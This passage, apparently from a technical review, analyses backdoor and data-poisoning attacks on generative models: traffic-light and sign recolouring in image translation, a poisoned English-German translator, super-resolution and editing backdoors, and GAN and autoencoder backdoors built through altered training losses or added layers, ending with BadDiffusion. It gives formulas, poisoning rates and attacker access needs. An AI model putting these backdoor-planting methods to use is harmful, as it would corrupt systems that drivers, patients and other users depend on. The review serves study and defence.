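| DeRaindrop, speed limit 30 to 80 | 6.25% | 3 | 0.173% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| RCAN, traffic light | 20% | 1 | 0.008% | 63.8% | 0.02% |
| RCAN, traffic sign | 20% | 1 | 0.023% | 7.4% | 0.00% |
| RCAN, traffic sign with trigger | 20% | 2 | 0.046% | 5.4% | 0.06% |

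(For the last row, the paper's text gives one sign per image and its table gives two. The table is probably right, since the share of pixels is exactly double that of the untriggered attack.)

The intended task hardly suffered. The largest loss in PSNR was 1.56%, for the triggered attack on DeRaindrop.

The low by-product figures for signs don't mean that those attacks failed, because a 30 sign already looks much like an 80 sign. If the similarity rose from 0.86 to 0.95, for instance, the formula would give 9.5%, and even a perfect result would give only 14%. A red light has less in common with a green one, which leaves more room for improvement, so the figures can't be compared between tasks. PSNR is a little more informative for the signs. It improved by 27.9% in DeRaindrop and 17.6% in RCAN. A change from 18 to 25 decibels, which is 28% by this formula, would mean that the squared error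 fell to a fifth.

These averages don't show how many lights came out clearly green. A car's software needs to assign each light a colour, so the success rate against a traffic-light recogniser would be more useful. Ding and colleagues give example pictures but no such rate.

They also tried to hide the pasted objects from people checking the data by using a program that predicts where viewers look and placing the objects elsewhere in the picture.

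### Results for translation

The third model, OpenNMT, translates text, and its training pairs are English and German sentences. In the untriggered attack, Ding and colleagues used poisoned pairs equal to about 0.03% of the dataset to make the model translate "Falling rock." as the German for "speed limit 100km/h". In the triggered attack, the model translated "trillion" as "Millionen" (millions), but only after the number 2, which made the figure in the German text a million times too small.

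BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU fell by 0.86% in the untriggered attack and 0.03% in the triggered one. The triggered attack used more poisoned pairs but had the smaller effect, so much of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The paper gives two figures for the share of sentence pairs altered in the triggered attack: 0.82% in the text and 0.0820% in the table. The table's figure is more plausible because the paper also reports that the attack changed 0.0014% of the words. If half of the altered pairs were positive examples with one changed word each, the average sentence would be about 29 words long at 0.0820%, but about 290 at 0.82%.

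These shares are far below those for images. One likely reason is that "Falling rock." is rare in ordinary text, so the training data contains few clean pairs, if any, with the correct translation.

### Why one model can learn both tasks

An image-translation model's architecture specifies little more than that it takes in one image and outputs another. The model learns its task, such as removing raindrops, from the difference between the two images in each training pair. If some pairs also differ in another way, the model learns that change as well.

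The pixel-by-pixel loss for an altered pair $(a, b)$ splits into two parts:

$$\|b - G(a)\|_1 = \sum_{\text{outside the lights}} |b - G(a)| + \sum_{\text{inside the lights}} |b - G(a)|$$

Training can reduce the second sum without increasing the first if the network can distinguish the pixels of a red light and has enough spare capacity to treat them differently. Large networks usually have that capacity, though Ding and colleagues note that a generative model can rarely fit its training data completely. If the attacker alters too few pairs, the model doesn't learn the second task, but altering too many makes it worse at the first.

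They found suitable numbers of altered pairs and objects by trial and error. They poisoned the dataset, trained the model, measured how well it performed the by-product task, and then raised or lowered the numbers, narrowing the range each time. A real attacker would need a copy of the data and a similar model to practise on.

The two tasks can interfere with each other when the second is more demanding. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained denoising and super-resolution models to output a picture of a bug whenever the input contained a trigger. Such a model has to discard the whole input picture, unlike one that recolours a light. The researchers found that the weight changes that helped one task often harmed the other. One of their remedies was to remove the part of each backdoor update that worked against the intended task.

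The choice of trigger also affected how well the model handled ordinary images. On these, a clean version of the denoising model DPIR had an SSIM of 0.894. A version backdoored with a square patch as the trigger scored only 0.744, while one backdoored with a faint pattern that the researchers had computed to push the model's output towards the bug scored 0.896. Jiang and colleagues call their attack the first backdoor attack on image-to-image networks, but Ding and colleagues had tested triggered attacks on two such networks five years earlier.

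Their attacker trains the model, which gives more control than access to data alone. *GoodDiffusion*, a 2026 paper on copyright protection for image-to-image diffusion models, has a formula that helps to show the difference. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) writes the loss of a backdoored model as

$$L_{total} = (1 - \pi)\, L_{clean} + \pi\, L_{poisoned}$$

where $\pi$ is the poisoning rate. Someone who controls training can give the poisoned part any weight, however few poisoned pairs there are. Someone who can only edit the data has to alter more pairs to increase $\pi$, and this makes discovery more likely.

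### Would the attack work on a real car?

The datasets in these experiments were small. The only size Ding and colleagues mention is 800 pairs, of which 6.25% is 50 and 20% is 160. Their results don't show whether an attacker would need to alter the same percentage of a million-pair dataset or roughly the same number of pairs. For backdoors in language models, the number matters more than the percentage, but nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on paired image models.

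A large driving dataset would also contain many real red lights. Suppose 20,000 stay red in the target images and the attacker adds 500 that turn green. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the $L_1$ loss for each pixel is lowest at the median of the targets, which stays red until half of the lights turn green. With a squared-error loss, the best output is the average, which is only 2.4% of the way from red to green. The untriggered attack should therefore fail on such a dataset unless the attacker alters a large share of its red lights.

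The triggered attack avoids this competition, as triggers in language models do. The 20,000 real lights even serve as extra negative examples, so a modest number of positive examples might be enough. The loss function implies this, but it needs testing.

Pasted lights look artificial, and a model could have learned to change only lights with the sharp edges of a cut-out. The tests on photographs from vehicles suggest that it didn't, since it also changed real lights and signs. But these tests used still images. A moving car's camera records the same light in many frames and from different distances, and the car may have other sensors. Ding and colleagues left the effect of these factors to future work and did not try the attack on a road.

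The attack may be easier than it appears because it doesn't depend on the original content of the altered pairs, so someone who contributes doctored pairs to a shared collection could probably achieve the same result. Ding and colleagues describe the untriggered translation attack as adding pairs to the dataset, so it already counts as data injection under the least-access rule.

### Later attacks on super-resolution

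Two attacks from 2025 use altered data alone. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked super-resolution models that take a low-resolution image and a sharp reference image of something similar, from which the model copies fine texture. They hid the trigger in the reference image, which users rarely examine, and replaced the target image with one fixed picture. The training set had 11,871 pairs, so their usual poisoning rate of 20% meant altering about 2,400.

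The results depended heavily on the model and the trigger. With a photo filter as the trigger, MASA-SR's output matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of 0.955 on one test set. With a colour shift, the SSIM was 0.064. The researchers think the colour shift failed because MASA-SR's training program randomly changes the colours of its images. The attack also did badly against a second model, TTSR, where no trigger achieved an SSIM above 0.40 on any test set. Some triggers also damaged ordinary performance. One that slightly warps the reference image reduced MASA-SR's SSIM on clean manga pictures from 0.898 to 0.409, which any user would notice.

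Replacing hundreds of different target images with the same picture is also easy to detect in the dataset. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried to make both halves of each pair look normal. The attack adds a faint computed pattern to the low-resolution image as the trigger. It then changes the high-resolution image slightly, as Nightshade does with captioned images, to bring its features closer to those of the attacker's picture. With 10% of the pairs altered, the attack succeeded 81–90% of the time across five models and three test sets.

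The choice of which pairs to alter affected the attack's success rate. At a 5% poisoning rate, choosing the pairs with the strongest influence on training raised the success rate in one model from 50% to 68%. At 10%, the gain was smaller, from 80% to 86%.

"Success" has a weaker meaning here than in the other attacks. A model that learned the altered pairs perfectly would output the altered high-resolution image, which still looks much like the original. Guo and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful when a classifier recognised the target picture in the output. They acknowledge that the model doesn't generate the complete target picture, but argue that traces of it are enough to mislead other software. When they ran ordinary image classifiers on the outputs for triggered images, the attack succeeded 67–79% of the time.

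But their trigger is itself designed to make super-resolution fail. They computed it by looking for the pattern that most increased the error of a separate super-resolution model. A clean model might therefore also produce misleading output from triggered images. The reported results for classifiers don't compare the poisoned model with a clean one on such images, so it's unclear how much of the harm comes from the poisoning.

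### Invisible triggers in image editing

Image-editing models take a picture and a written instruction, such as "change the church to a mosque", and return the edited picture. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these models, InstructPix2Pix. Their trigger was an invisible watermark, made with software that people normally use to mark an image's origin. In 10% of the training examples, they watermarked the source image and replaced the edited version with a fixed picture.

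With StegaStamp, the best of three watermarking programs, the backdoor worked on 95.6% of watermarked images, and the model still edited ordinary images about as well as a clean one. Chen and colleagues got this result by adding a term to the loss that compares the finished image with the target pixel by pixel. With the standard loss, the success rate was 62.4% for StegaStamp and 34.2% for another program, RoSteALS. An attacker with access only to the data would therefore get a much less reliable backdoor. The version with the added loss term counts as logic corruption.

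The backdoor was also fragile. It worked on 85% of watermarked images after JPEG compression, but on only 20% after cropping and resizing, 20% after blurring and 2% after rotation. The proposed use is for people to protect their photographs by watermarking them so that editing models won't alter them, but rotating a photograph first would usually defeat this protection.

Other experiments show similar backdoors in related models:

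- Zhang and Ye (2023), in *Backdoor Attack against Face Sketch Synthesis*, poisoned the data of models that turn photographs of faces into sketches, which police can use when searching for suspects. Photographs with the trigger produced unusable sketches.
- *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes a trigger that makes a model replace an ordinary portrait with an explicit image of similar composition. At a 5% poisoning rate, success ranged from 74% to 100% across two versions of Stable Diffusion and two datasets. At 1% the results varied more widely.
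- *MixBridge* (2025) combines several triggers in one image-to-image model, each with its own set of poisoned pairs.

### Invisible marks without pairs

Altering every image in a dataset can also affect a model that doesn't learn from pairs. In *Invisible Threats in the Data*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an encoder to hide a short string in each training image as faint noise. They then trained StyleGAN3, an unconditional GAN, on the altered images without changing the model or its training program. The images came from LSUN, a dataset of millions of photographs in categories such as churches, cats and buses.

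The researchers describe the result as an invisible backdoor, but the evidence for this is weak. They write that the poisoned model had a higher FID than the clean one, but in their table its FID is slightly lower, at 18.70 against 18.91. They also describe a large drop in accuracy when classifiers used images from the poisoned model, but in the table accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all four classifiers and rose for three.

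The tables show that StyleGAN3 can train on marked images and still produce pictures of normal quality. The reported tests don't establish that the hidden string survives in the generated pictures or that it causes any malicious behaviour. StyleGAN3 also takes no input image that someone could mark. The work demonstrates a way to alter training data invisibly, but not a backdoor. The method also requires altering every image, an obstacle the researchers say they hope to remove.

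### Medical images

Hospitals and researchers use models trained on paired scans to turn one kind of scan into another, for example to produce a synthetic CT image from an MRI scan when planning radiotherapy. If altered pairs also taught such a model to add or erase a small detail, the result could be dangerous, and someone who sees only the output might not notice the mistake. No published experiment appears to have tested a poisoning attack on this kind of model.

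The closest work covers related problems. In *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) studied a GAN that several institutions train together without sharing their images. They found that a trigger covering less than 0.5% of the image area could corrupt the shared model. But this GAN creates new medical images rather than translating a particular patient's scan.

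*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an evasion attack on trained models that turn raw scanner data into pictures. The attacker searches for a small change to the raw data that creates a false detail in a chosen region and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The search minimises one error inside the region and another outside it, much as training on altered traffic-light pairs does. A poisoned model could in principle learn to add such details by itself, but this attack doesn't show how many altered scans that would take.

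## Changing the training objective of autoencoders and GANs

An attacker who runs the training can change the loss to specify what an autoencoder or a GAN should produce when it receives a trigger, which someone who can only edit the training files cannot do. Sun and colleagues call logic corruption the most dangerous form of poisoning, because the attacker can target both the loss function and the structure of the model.

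### Autoencoders with a second target

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) introduced the first backdoor attacks on autoencoders and GANs in *BAAAN*. Their autoencoders were simpler than VAEs, with a loss $L(x, x')$ that only measures the difference between an image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$.

The attacker trains the model normally on some batches. On the others, the training program stamps a coloured square on each image, passes the stamped image through the network, and compares the output with a target image $x_t$ instead of the input:

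$$\text{clean batch: } L(x, x') \qquad \text{triggered batch: } L(x_t, x')$$

Salem and colleagues stamped a square trigger on a copy of every training image and trained on both sets, so triggered batches were common in their experiments. The square covered between 2% and 5% of the image. The target output was a fixed picture in one version and the negative of the input in the other. The negative is harder to learn because the network has to keep every detail of the input while reversing light and dark.

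The researchers used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The next table gives mean squared errors, and its last two columns show how much worse the backdoored model reconstructed ordinary images than a clean model did.

| Dataset | Triggered error, fixed picture | Triggered error, negative | Added error on clean images, fixed picture | Added error on clean images, negative |
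| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | About 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | About 0 | 0.0107 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| CelebA | About 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

On CelebA, the model that produced negatives had an error of 0.0036 on triggered images and 0.0031 on clean ones, so it did the hidden task almost as well as the intended one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both figures correspond to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range. The backdoor raised the error on clean images by roughly 16% from a clean model's 0.0027 or so, but a user without a clean model for comparison would have no reason to suspect anything.

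Companies use autoencoders to detect fraud. A model trained on ordinary records reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large error is a warning sign. Salem and colleagues warn that a backdoor could evade such a system, but they did not test this. The attack they demonstrated would have the opposite effect, because it makes the output differ from the input, which raises the error. To hide a fraudulent record, an attacker would need the model to reconstruct it accurately. Ordinary training teaches a model to reconstruct whatever is in its dataset, so injecting similar fraudulent records might be enough, without any change to the loss.

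### GANs with a second discriminator

Salem and colleagues put the trigger for a GAN in the generator's latent code, setting the code's last value to −100, because the generator doesn't receive an image on which an attacker could stamp a square.

Such an extreme value is rare, and it probably also makes the backdoor easier to learn. Suppose a unit in the generator's first layer multiplies the last value by a weight of 0.05. An ordinary value of 1 adds 0.05 to the unit's input, while the trigger subtracts 5, so a small weight can separate the two cases and hardly affect ordinary pictures.

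The researchers trained the generator against two discriminators at once. The first, $D$, learns to tell images generated from ordinary codes $z$ from real images in the original dataset. The second, $D_{bd}$, learns to tell images generated from triggered codes $z_{bd}$ from real examples of the target distribution. Training adjusts the generator's weights to maximise

$$L_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

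(This is a common variant of the generator's usual loss. Both versions favour images that the discriminator scores highly.)

The second discriminator ties the target images to the trigger. With one discriminator and a mixed dataset, as in plain injection, the generator could make target images from any code. With two, if target and ordinary images differ, $D$ gives a low score to a target image made from an ordinary code, and $D_{bd}$ gives a low score to an ordinary image made from a triggered code.

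On ordinary codes, the backdoored generators had FIDs of 4.4 for MNIST (0.8% worse than a clean GAN), 8.7 for CIFAR-10 (1.25% better) and 5.5 for CelebA (about 2% better). The target distributions were subsets of the original data: the digits 0 to 4, three CIFAR-10 classes, and female faces. Triggered images had somewhat higher FIDs than images from a clean GAN restricted to the same classes.

With targets like these, each triggered picture looks ordinary, and the harm comes from which pictures the generator produces. For example, an attacker could take a generator that normally produces faces of both men and women and make it produce a training set with no men. Salem and colleagues mention unfair data as a possible use of the attack.

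In a harder test, a generator of CIFAR-10 photographs had to produce handwritten digits when triggered. The digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's. The FID on ordinary codes was again 8.7, but the paper describes it here as 1.6% worse than the clean score. Rounding can't explain why the same score is better than clean in one test and worse in another, so the clean baselines must have differed by more than either effect. Differences of one or two percent in these tests therefore probably don't mean anything.

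The researchers also tried a single picture as the target. The generator reproduced it with an error of approximately zero.

### Stealth plus fidelity

The two-discriminator method is expensive. The attacker needs the training data and has to train three networks together from the beginning, which is impractical for the largest generators. It also works only for GANs. Rawat and colleagues therefore proposed a more general loss for the backdoored generator $G^*$:

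$$L_{adv} = L_{stealth} + \lambda \cdot L_{fidelity}$$

The fidelity term measures how far the triggered outputs are from what the attacker wants:

$$L_{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{z^* \sim P_{trigger}}\,\|G^*(z^*) - \rho(z^*)\|^2$$

Here $P_{trigger}$ is the distribution of triggered codes, and $\rho$ is the attacker's rule that assigns a target output to each code. With one trigger and one target picture, the term is $\|G^*(z_{trigger}) - x_{target}\|^2$.

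The stealth term keeps ordinary outputs normal, and the attacker can choose between two forms of it. An attacker who trains a GAN from scratch uses the generator's normal loss:

$$L_{stealth} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_z}[\log(1 - D(G^*(z)))]$$

An attacker who starts with a finished clean generator $G$ instead penalises any departure from its output:

$$L_{stealth} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_z}\,\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|^2$$

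This second form requires no training images, because the attacker can draw unlimited random codes and use the clean generator to produce the correct output for each.

$\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Rawat and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000. Higher values made the triggered picture more accurate but disturbed the ordinary ones more. Any value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack, and they used 1 in their other experiments. They attribute this tolerance to the size of their generators, which had over 2.3 million weights, and expect much smaller models to need more careful tuning of $\lambda$.

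### How many triggers, and how rare

A trigger set has to meet two conditions, the first of which is that it must be large enough. A generator always returns the same output for the same code, so the attacker needs at least as many triggered codes as there are different target outputs. One code is enough for a single picture of a devil's face, but a continuous distribution of pictures needs infinitely many. A trigger that sets one latent value to −100 meets this condition, because the other values can still vary freely.

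The second condition, mentioned earlier, is that random sampling must have zero probability of hitting the trigger set if the target outputs never occur in the normal data. If this probability were $p > 0$, at least a share $p$ of the ordinary outputs would be target outputs.

A single point meets this condition, and so do some infinite sets. Rawat and colleagues tested codes with 100 values, the first 50 exactly zero and the last 50 random. No single value is unusual, but a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing an exact zero. Computers round numbers, so the real probability of producing such a code is extremely small rather than zero. The condition doesn't apply if the targets overlap with the normal data, as female faces do in a dataset of faces.

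A real network can't achieve perfect stealth with a trigger that lies among the ordinary codes. Because the generator is continuous, codes very close to the trigger also produce abnormal pictures, and random sampling may hit one of them. An attacker therefore wants this neighbourhood to be as small as possible. When the researchers generated pictures along a path through the trigger, the output changed very abruptly from digit to devil and back.

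### Four ways to build the backdoor

The crudest method doesn't use the stealth and fidelity terms. The attacker trains a second generator on the target and adds a switch:

$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{target}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This bypass leaves ordinary outputs unchanged and gives the attacker any output the second generator can produce. But anyone who inspects the model's structure will find two parallel networks and a branch between them. The bypass is therefore a serious threat mainly when the victim can't inspect the model, for instance because it runs on somebody else's server.

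**Training with adversarial loss (TrAIL)** builds the backdoor while the generator learns its normal task. The attacker trains the generator as usual but adds the fidelity term to its loss. This requires the training data, the expertise to train a generative model, and a standard architecture that won't arouse suspicion. Unlike the method with two discriminators, TrAIL also works for VAEs, whose own loss serves as the stealth term.

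**Retraining with distillation (ReD)** starts from a copy of a trained generator. The attacker retrains the copy to imitate the original on random codes and to produce the target when given the trigger. The architecture stays the same. To make the change harder to spot, the attacker can retrain only some of the layers or add a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values.

**Retraining with expansion (ReX)** leaves the original weights alone and adds new units beside them in several consecutive layers. The original and new units receive the same input where the expansion begins. In the layers between, each group passes signals only to its own kind. The two groups meet again in the last expanded layer, whose output is

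$$\sigma(W h + W^* h^* + b)$$

where $h$ and $h^*$ are the values of the original and new units, and $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function. The attacker freezes $W$ and $b$, along with all the other original weights, and trains only the new ones. For an ordinary code, the new contribution $W^* h^*$ has to be close to zero, so that the original picture comes through. For the trigger, it has to supply whatever turns a digit into a devil. The block of zeros between the two groups is visible in the weights if someone checks for it.

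| Method | Original training data | Finished generator | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two discriminators (BAAAN) | Needed | Not needed | Adds a discriminator for triggered output |
| TrAIL | Needed | Not needed | Adds the fidelity term to normal training |
| ReD | Not needed | Needed | Retrains existing weights |
| ReX | Not needed | Needed | Trains new units beside frozen weights |
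| Bypass | Not needed | Needed | Adds a second generator and a switch |

Anyone who can download a model can use the last three methods. The attacker still needs examples of the target, but one picture may be enough. The attack can work even if whoever trained the original model did everything correctly, because the attacker only has to persuade others to download the altered copy.

### Results on digits and small photographs

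Rawat and colleagues tested the methods on DCGAN, an early GAN architecture for images, with latent codes of 100 values. The target was the devil's face, and the triggers were randomly drawn codes. Each number in the next table is an average over five triggers. Target distortion is the sum of squared pixel differences from the target picture.

| Generator | Target distortion, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Target distortion, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
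| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | – | 7.68 | – | 51.43 |
| Two discriminators | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1.023 | 54.31 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | 2.261 | 53.56 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.003 | 51.52 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.003 | 51.63 |

All these distortions are tiny. By comparison, of a million pictures from the clean digit generator, the one closest to the devil's face had a distortion of 1,820. The largest distortion for digits, 0.407 over 784 pixels, amounts to a typical error of about 0.02 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. All four methods gave the attacker an almost perfect copy of the target, and ReD was the most accurate on both datasets.

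The differences in FID mean less than they appear to. On digits, ReX's FID is 0.7 better than the clean generator's, although ReX was built to reproduce that generator's output. The paper gives two figures for the summed squared error between ReX's ordinary pictures and the originals, 0.005 and 0.084. Even the larger figure amounts to a difference of only about 0.01 per pixel, too little to make the digits visibly better. A gap of 0.7 on this dataset is therefore probably within measurement error.

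Only the method with two discriminators had a clearly larger gap on digits, with an FID 27% worse than the clean generator's. Salem and colleagues had found a change of under 1% for the same method. The two groups used different GAN architectures and targets, and the later group may have tuned a competing method less carefully than its developers did. The difference suggests that the method can be stealthy but is harder to implement well.

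The attacks also worked on a digit-generating VAE with only 195,000 weights. TrAIL, ReD and ReX all kept its FID within 0.7 of the clean model's score of 35.8. TrAIL had the largest target distortion, at 2.0.

TrAIL was more sensitive to the choice of trigger. A trigger code of 100 zeros ruined the digit generator, raising its FID from about 8 to 278. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger didn't produce the devil's face properly, and the target distortion was 257. Rawat and colleagues could not find a value of $\lambda$ that fixed this. ReD and ReX reproduced the target accurately with this trigger and with a code of 100 values all set to 100, which is far outside the normal range.

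Larger trigger sets made the attack harder. When every code that began with 50 zeros had to produce the devil's face, the average distortion was 7.8 for ReD and 22.7 for ReX. The researchers then replaced the single face with a distribution of pictures of clothing on a white background. To serve as the rule $\rho$, they first trained a separate GAN to make such pictures from 50 random values.

ReD learned the clothing better than ReX, with an FID of 0.97 against 3.67 (the separate GAN scored 0.41). But ReD also changed the ordinary digits much more, by 17.3 in summed squared error compared with 0.9 for ReX. An error of 17.3 is a typical change of 0.15 per pixel. A user who had the original generator could easily detect such a change by giving both models the same codes.

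### A stop sign in a generator of faces

StyleGAN produces photographs of human faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Training it takes about 41 days on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, so most users would rather download a trained copy. Rawat and colleagues used a variant of ReX to make such a copy produce a picture of a stop sign when given one randomly chosen input code.

The attack exploits how StyleGAN handles its latent code. A small network first converts the code's 512 values into another 512 values. StyleGAN then copies these into 18 places in the large network that draws the face. Normally all 18 copies are identical. If they can differ, the large network receives 18 × 512 = 9,216 independent values and can draw many things that aren't faces.

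The researchers first searched for a set of 9,216 values that makes the unmodified drawing network produce a stop sign. The resulting sign was easy to recognise, despite visible flaws in its middle and in the background. They then replaced the copying step with a new layer that has 512 inputs and 9,216 outputs, and trained it to output the stop-sign values for the trigger and the usual 18 copies for every other input.

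The new layer has about 512 × 9,216 = 4.7 million weights, or 18% of StyleGAN's original 26.2 million. The two steps together took less than a day on the same kind of GPU. Across 10,000 ordinary codes, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average, and the stop sign looked no worse than it had after the search.

This is the best evidence that an attacker can use little computation to corrupt a large generator that others spent weeks training. Rawat and colleagues consider the additional 18% substantial, but not enough to cause immediate alarm. Someone who compares the model with the published architecture should still notice that a step that had no weights is now a layer with millions of them. An attacker would probably also have to supply modified code, because the altered model does not fit the standard code.

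A second case involved WaveGAN, a GAN that generates sound as a series of 16,384 numbers, about one second of audio. The victim model produced excerpts of Bach piano music, and the attacker wanted it to produce a drum sound for ten chosen codes. Training the model directly on the drum sound was difficult because WaveGAN passes its output through a long filter that weakens the training signal. The researchers therefore worked out what the drum sound should look like before the filter and used that as the target.

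ReD and ReX both reproduced the drum sound well, with distortions of 0.43 and 0.42, but ReD changed the piano music far more. Its summed squared error on the music was 3,029, or about 0.43 per number, compared with 1.4 for ReX. A difference of 0.43 is very large on the usual audio scale from −1 to 1, but it may overstate the damage, because a slight shift in time changes almost every number in a recording without changing how it sounds. ReX is still clearly the safer choice for an attacker here, which fits with its frozen weights.

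### Who chooses the latent code?

The main practical objection to these attacks on GANs is that an attacker who cannot influence the latent codes has almost no chance of activating the backdoor. Salem and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit codes to the model, which might be true if the attacker is an employee or if the service accepts codes from its customers.

One of Rawat and colleagues' two answers to this objection is that the attacker may know the random seed, because example code published with a model can fix it, as the official StyleGAN example does. The attacker can then calculate, say, the tenth latent code that the user's program will draw, and train the backdoor to respond to it.

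This could work, but if the target appears among the first few pictures, the first people who run the example will see it and warn others, and if it appears much later, most users will never get that far. Changing the seed or drawing the codes in a different order also removes the threat from that run. None of the experiments tested whether users of a published model keep the seed that comes with it.

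The other answer is Rawat and colleagues' argument, described earlier, that even the possibility of malicious output harms a company. They expect a compliance officer to shut down a generator as soon as it becomes known that some input makes it produce offensive or illegal material. An attacker could cause this by publishing the trigger, because anyone with a copy of the model could then confirm that the backdoor exists.

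The strength of this argument depends on how unusual such hidden outputs are. The evasion attack by Pasquini and colleagues searches clean GANs for codes that produce pictures unrelated to the training data. StyleGAN's drawing network could make a recognisable stop sign before anyone tampered with it. If one bad input were enough to condemn a model, many clean models would fail too. Still, a deliberately planted picture of something illegal is worse for a company than an accidental one, especially if the model reproduces it perfectly. But the argument is about legal and commercial reactions, and the experiments provide no evidence about those.

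### Later work on autoencoders

Researchers have since attacked autoencoders that learn to compress images. In these systems, an encoder writes the compressed file and a decoder reads it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) modifies the encoder's weights rather than poisoning the data, because the original picture is also the training target. The attack leaves the decoder unchanged, so a recipient with a sound decoder can still see a corrupted picture.

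The triggers in this attack are faint patterns in an image's frequencies (its mixture of coarse and fine detail) rather than visible squares. One model can hold several triggers with different effects. A follow-up, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), made the triggers more resistant to processing that a defender might apply to pictures before compression, and made the attack more effective against other vision software that analyses the decompressed picture. The objection about latent codes doesn't apply here, because an attacker who can get a picture into the system can supply the trigger.

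### Later work on GANs

Jin and Li poisoned the discriminator of a medical GAN that several hospitals train together. An attacker in such a project controls only one participant's data and has no access to the central server, but can influence the discriminator because it learns from the participants' images. Jin and Li corrupted it in the same way as earlier researchers had poisoned classifiers, and it then gave the shared generator misleading feedback. This attack requires less access than the other attacks on GANs in this section.

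*Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) found that backdoor attacks on GANs and diffusion models had converged on one form of loss: the model's original loss plus $\lambda$ times a backdoor loss. This is essentially the sum of stealth and fidelity again. The paper applied it to DCGAN, to the super-resolution model SRGAN, and to CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of images without paired examples. For DCGAN, the backdoor loss was

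$$L_b = 1 - SSIM(G(z_b), y_b)$$

where $y_b$ is the target picture and $z_b$ a triggered code. For SRGAN and CycleGAN, the trigger was noise in the input image, which an attacker can supply more easily than a latent code.

The triggered codes for DCGAN are ordinary codes passed through a function that turns every value into a number between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing such a code at random is practically zero, though not exactly zero as the condition requires. A random value falls between 0 and 1 about 34% of the time, so all 100 values in a code do with probability $0.34^{100}$, or less than one in $10^{46}$.

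The backdoor had little effect on the quality of ordinary output, and training took about 1.2 times as long for SRGAN and 1.14 times for CycleGAN. Further training with only the original loss made triggered pictures somewhat worse, but they remained recognisable, so a developer can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded GAN. The paper also suggests that owners could use such a backdoor to prove a stolen model is theirs. It found no general method for choosing $\lambda$, which still has to be set by trial and error.

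The claims in *VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025) are harder to assess. Faisal and Jhuma gave a GAN a third network, which makes small changes to training images. They report that poisoned pictures can look better than clean ones, even after Stable Diffusion has processed the GAN's output. But they started from a single training image and measured success with a score of their own. They also guided Stable Diffusion with different edge-detection methods for clean and poisoned images, which alone could explain the difference in quality.

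In their work on StyleGAN3, Yang and colleagues criticised the methods of Rawat and colleagues for requiring changes to the generator. Yang's group altered only the training data, but their tests don't establish that this produced a working backdoor, as described in the previous section. An attacker who wants a reliable trigger in an ordinary GAN still seems to need control of the training or the finished weights.

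The tools for such attacks are now public. Rawat and colleagues published notebooks and models for the StyleGAN and WaveGAN cases. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing the security of models, includes a function that plants a backdoor in a generator, given a trigger, a target and a value for $\lambda$. These tools help defenders make test cases but also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

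Most research on backdoors in text-to-image models now concerns diffusion models, according to *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026). That paper extends backdoors to image generators that, like language models, produce their output one token at a time. Many of these generators use an autoencoder to convert pictures into tokens, and latent diffusion models use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to convert between pixels and the compressed images on which they work. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026) describes how a backdoor in the encoder of such a VAE interferes with the detection of watermarks hidden in the diffusion model's starting noise.

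## Corrupting diffusion models through the noise process, the text encoder or an add-on

A diffusion model starts from random noise, much as a GAN starts from a random latent code, and an attacker can hide a trigger in that noise. The model removes the noise gradually, often in 1,000 steps, so the trigger has to steer it through all of them. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, which does this by training the model on a second noise process that leads from the attacker's picture to noise containing the trigger. When the model reverses this process, starting from noise that contains the trigger, it produces the attacker's picture.

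### The second noise process

BadDiffusion trains on most samples in the usual way, mixing a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$. For the poisoned samples, it builds the noisy image differently:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, y + (1 - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\, r + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the attacker's target picture, and $r$ is an ordinary training image with the trigger pasted onto it. As $t$ increases, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ falls from close to 1 to close to 0, so $x'_t$ gradually changes from almost exactly the target to the triggered image plus noise.

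This is the ordinary process with a shifted starting point. Subtracting $r$ from both sides gives

$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y - r) + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

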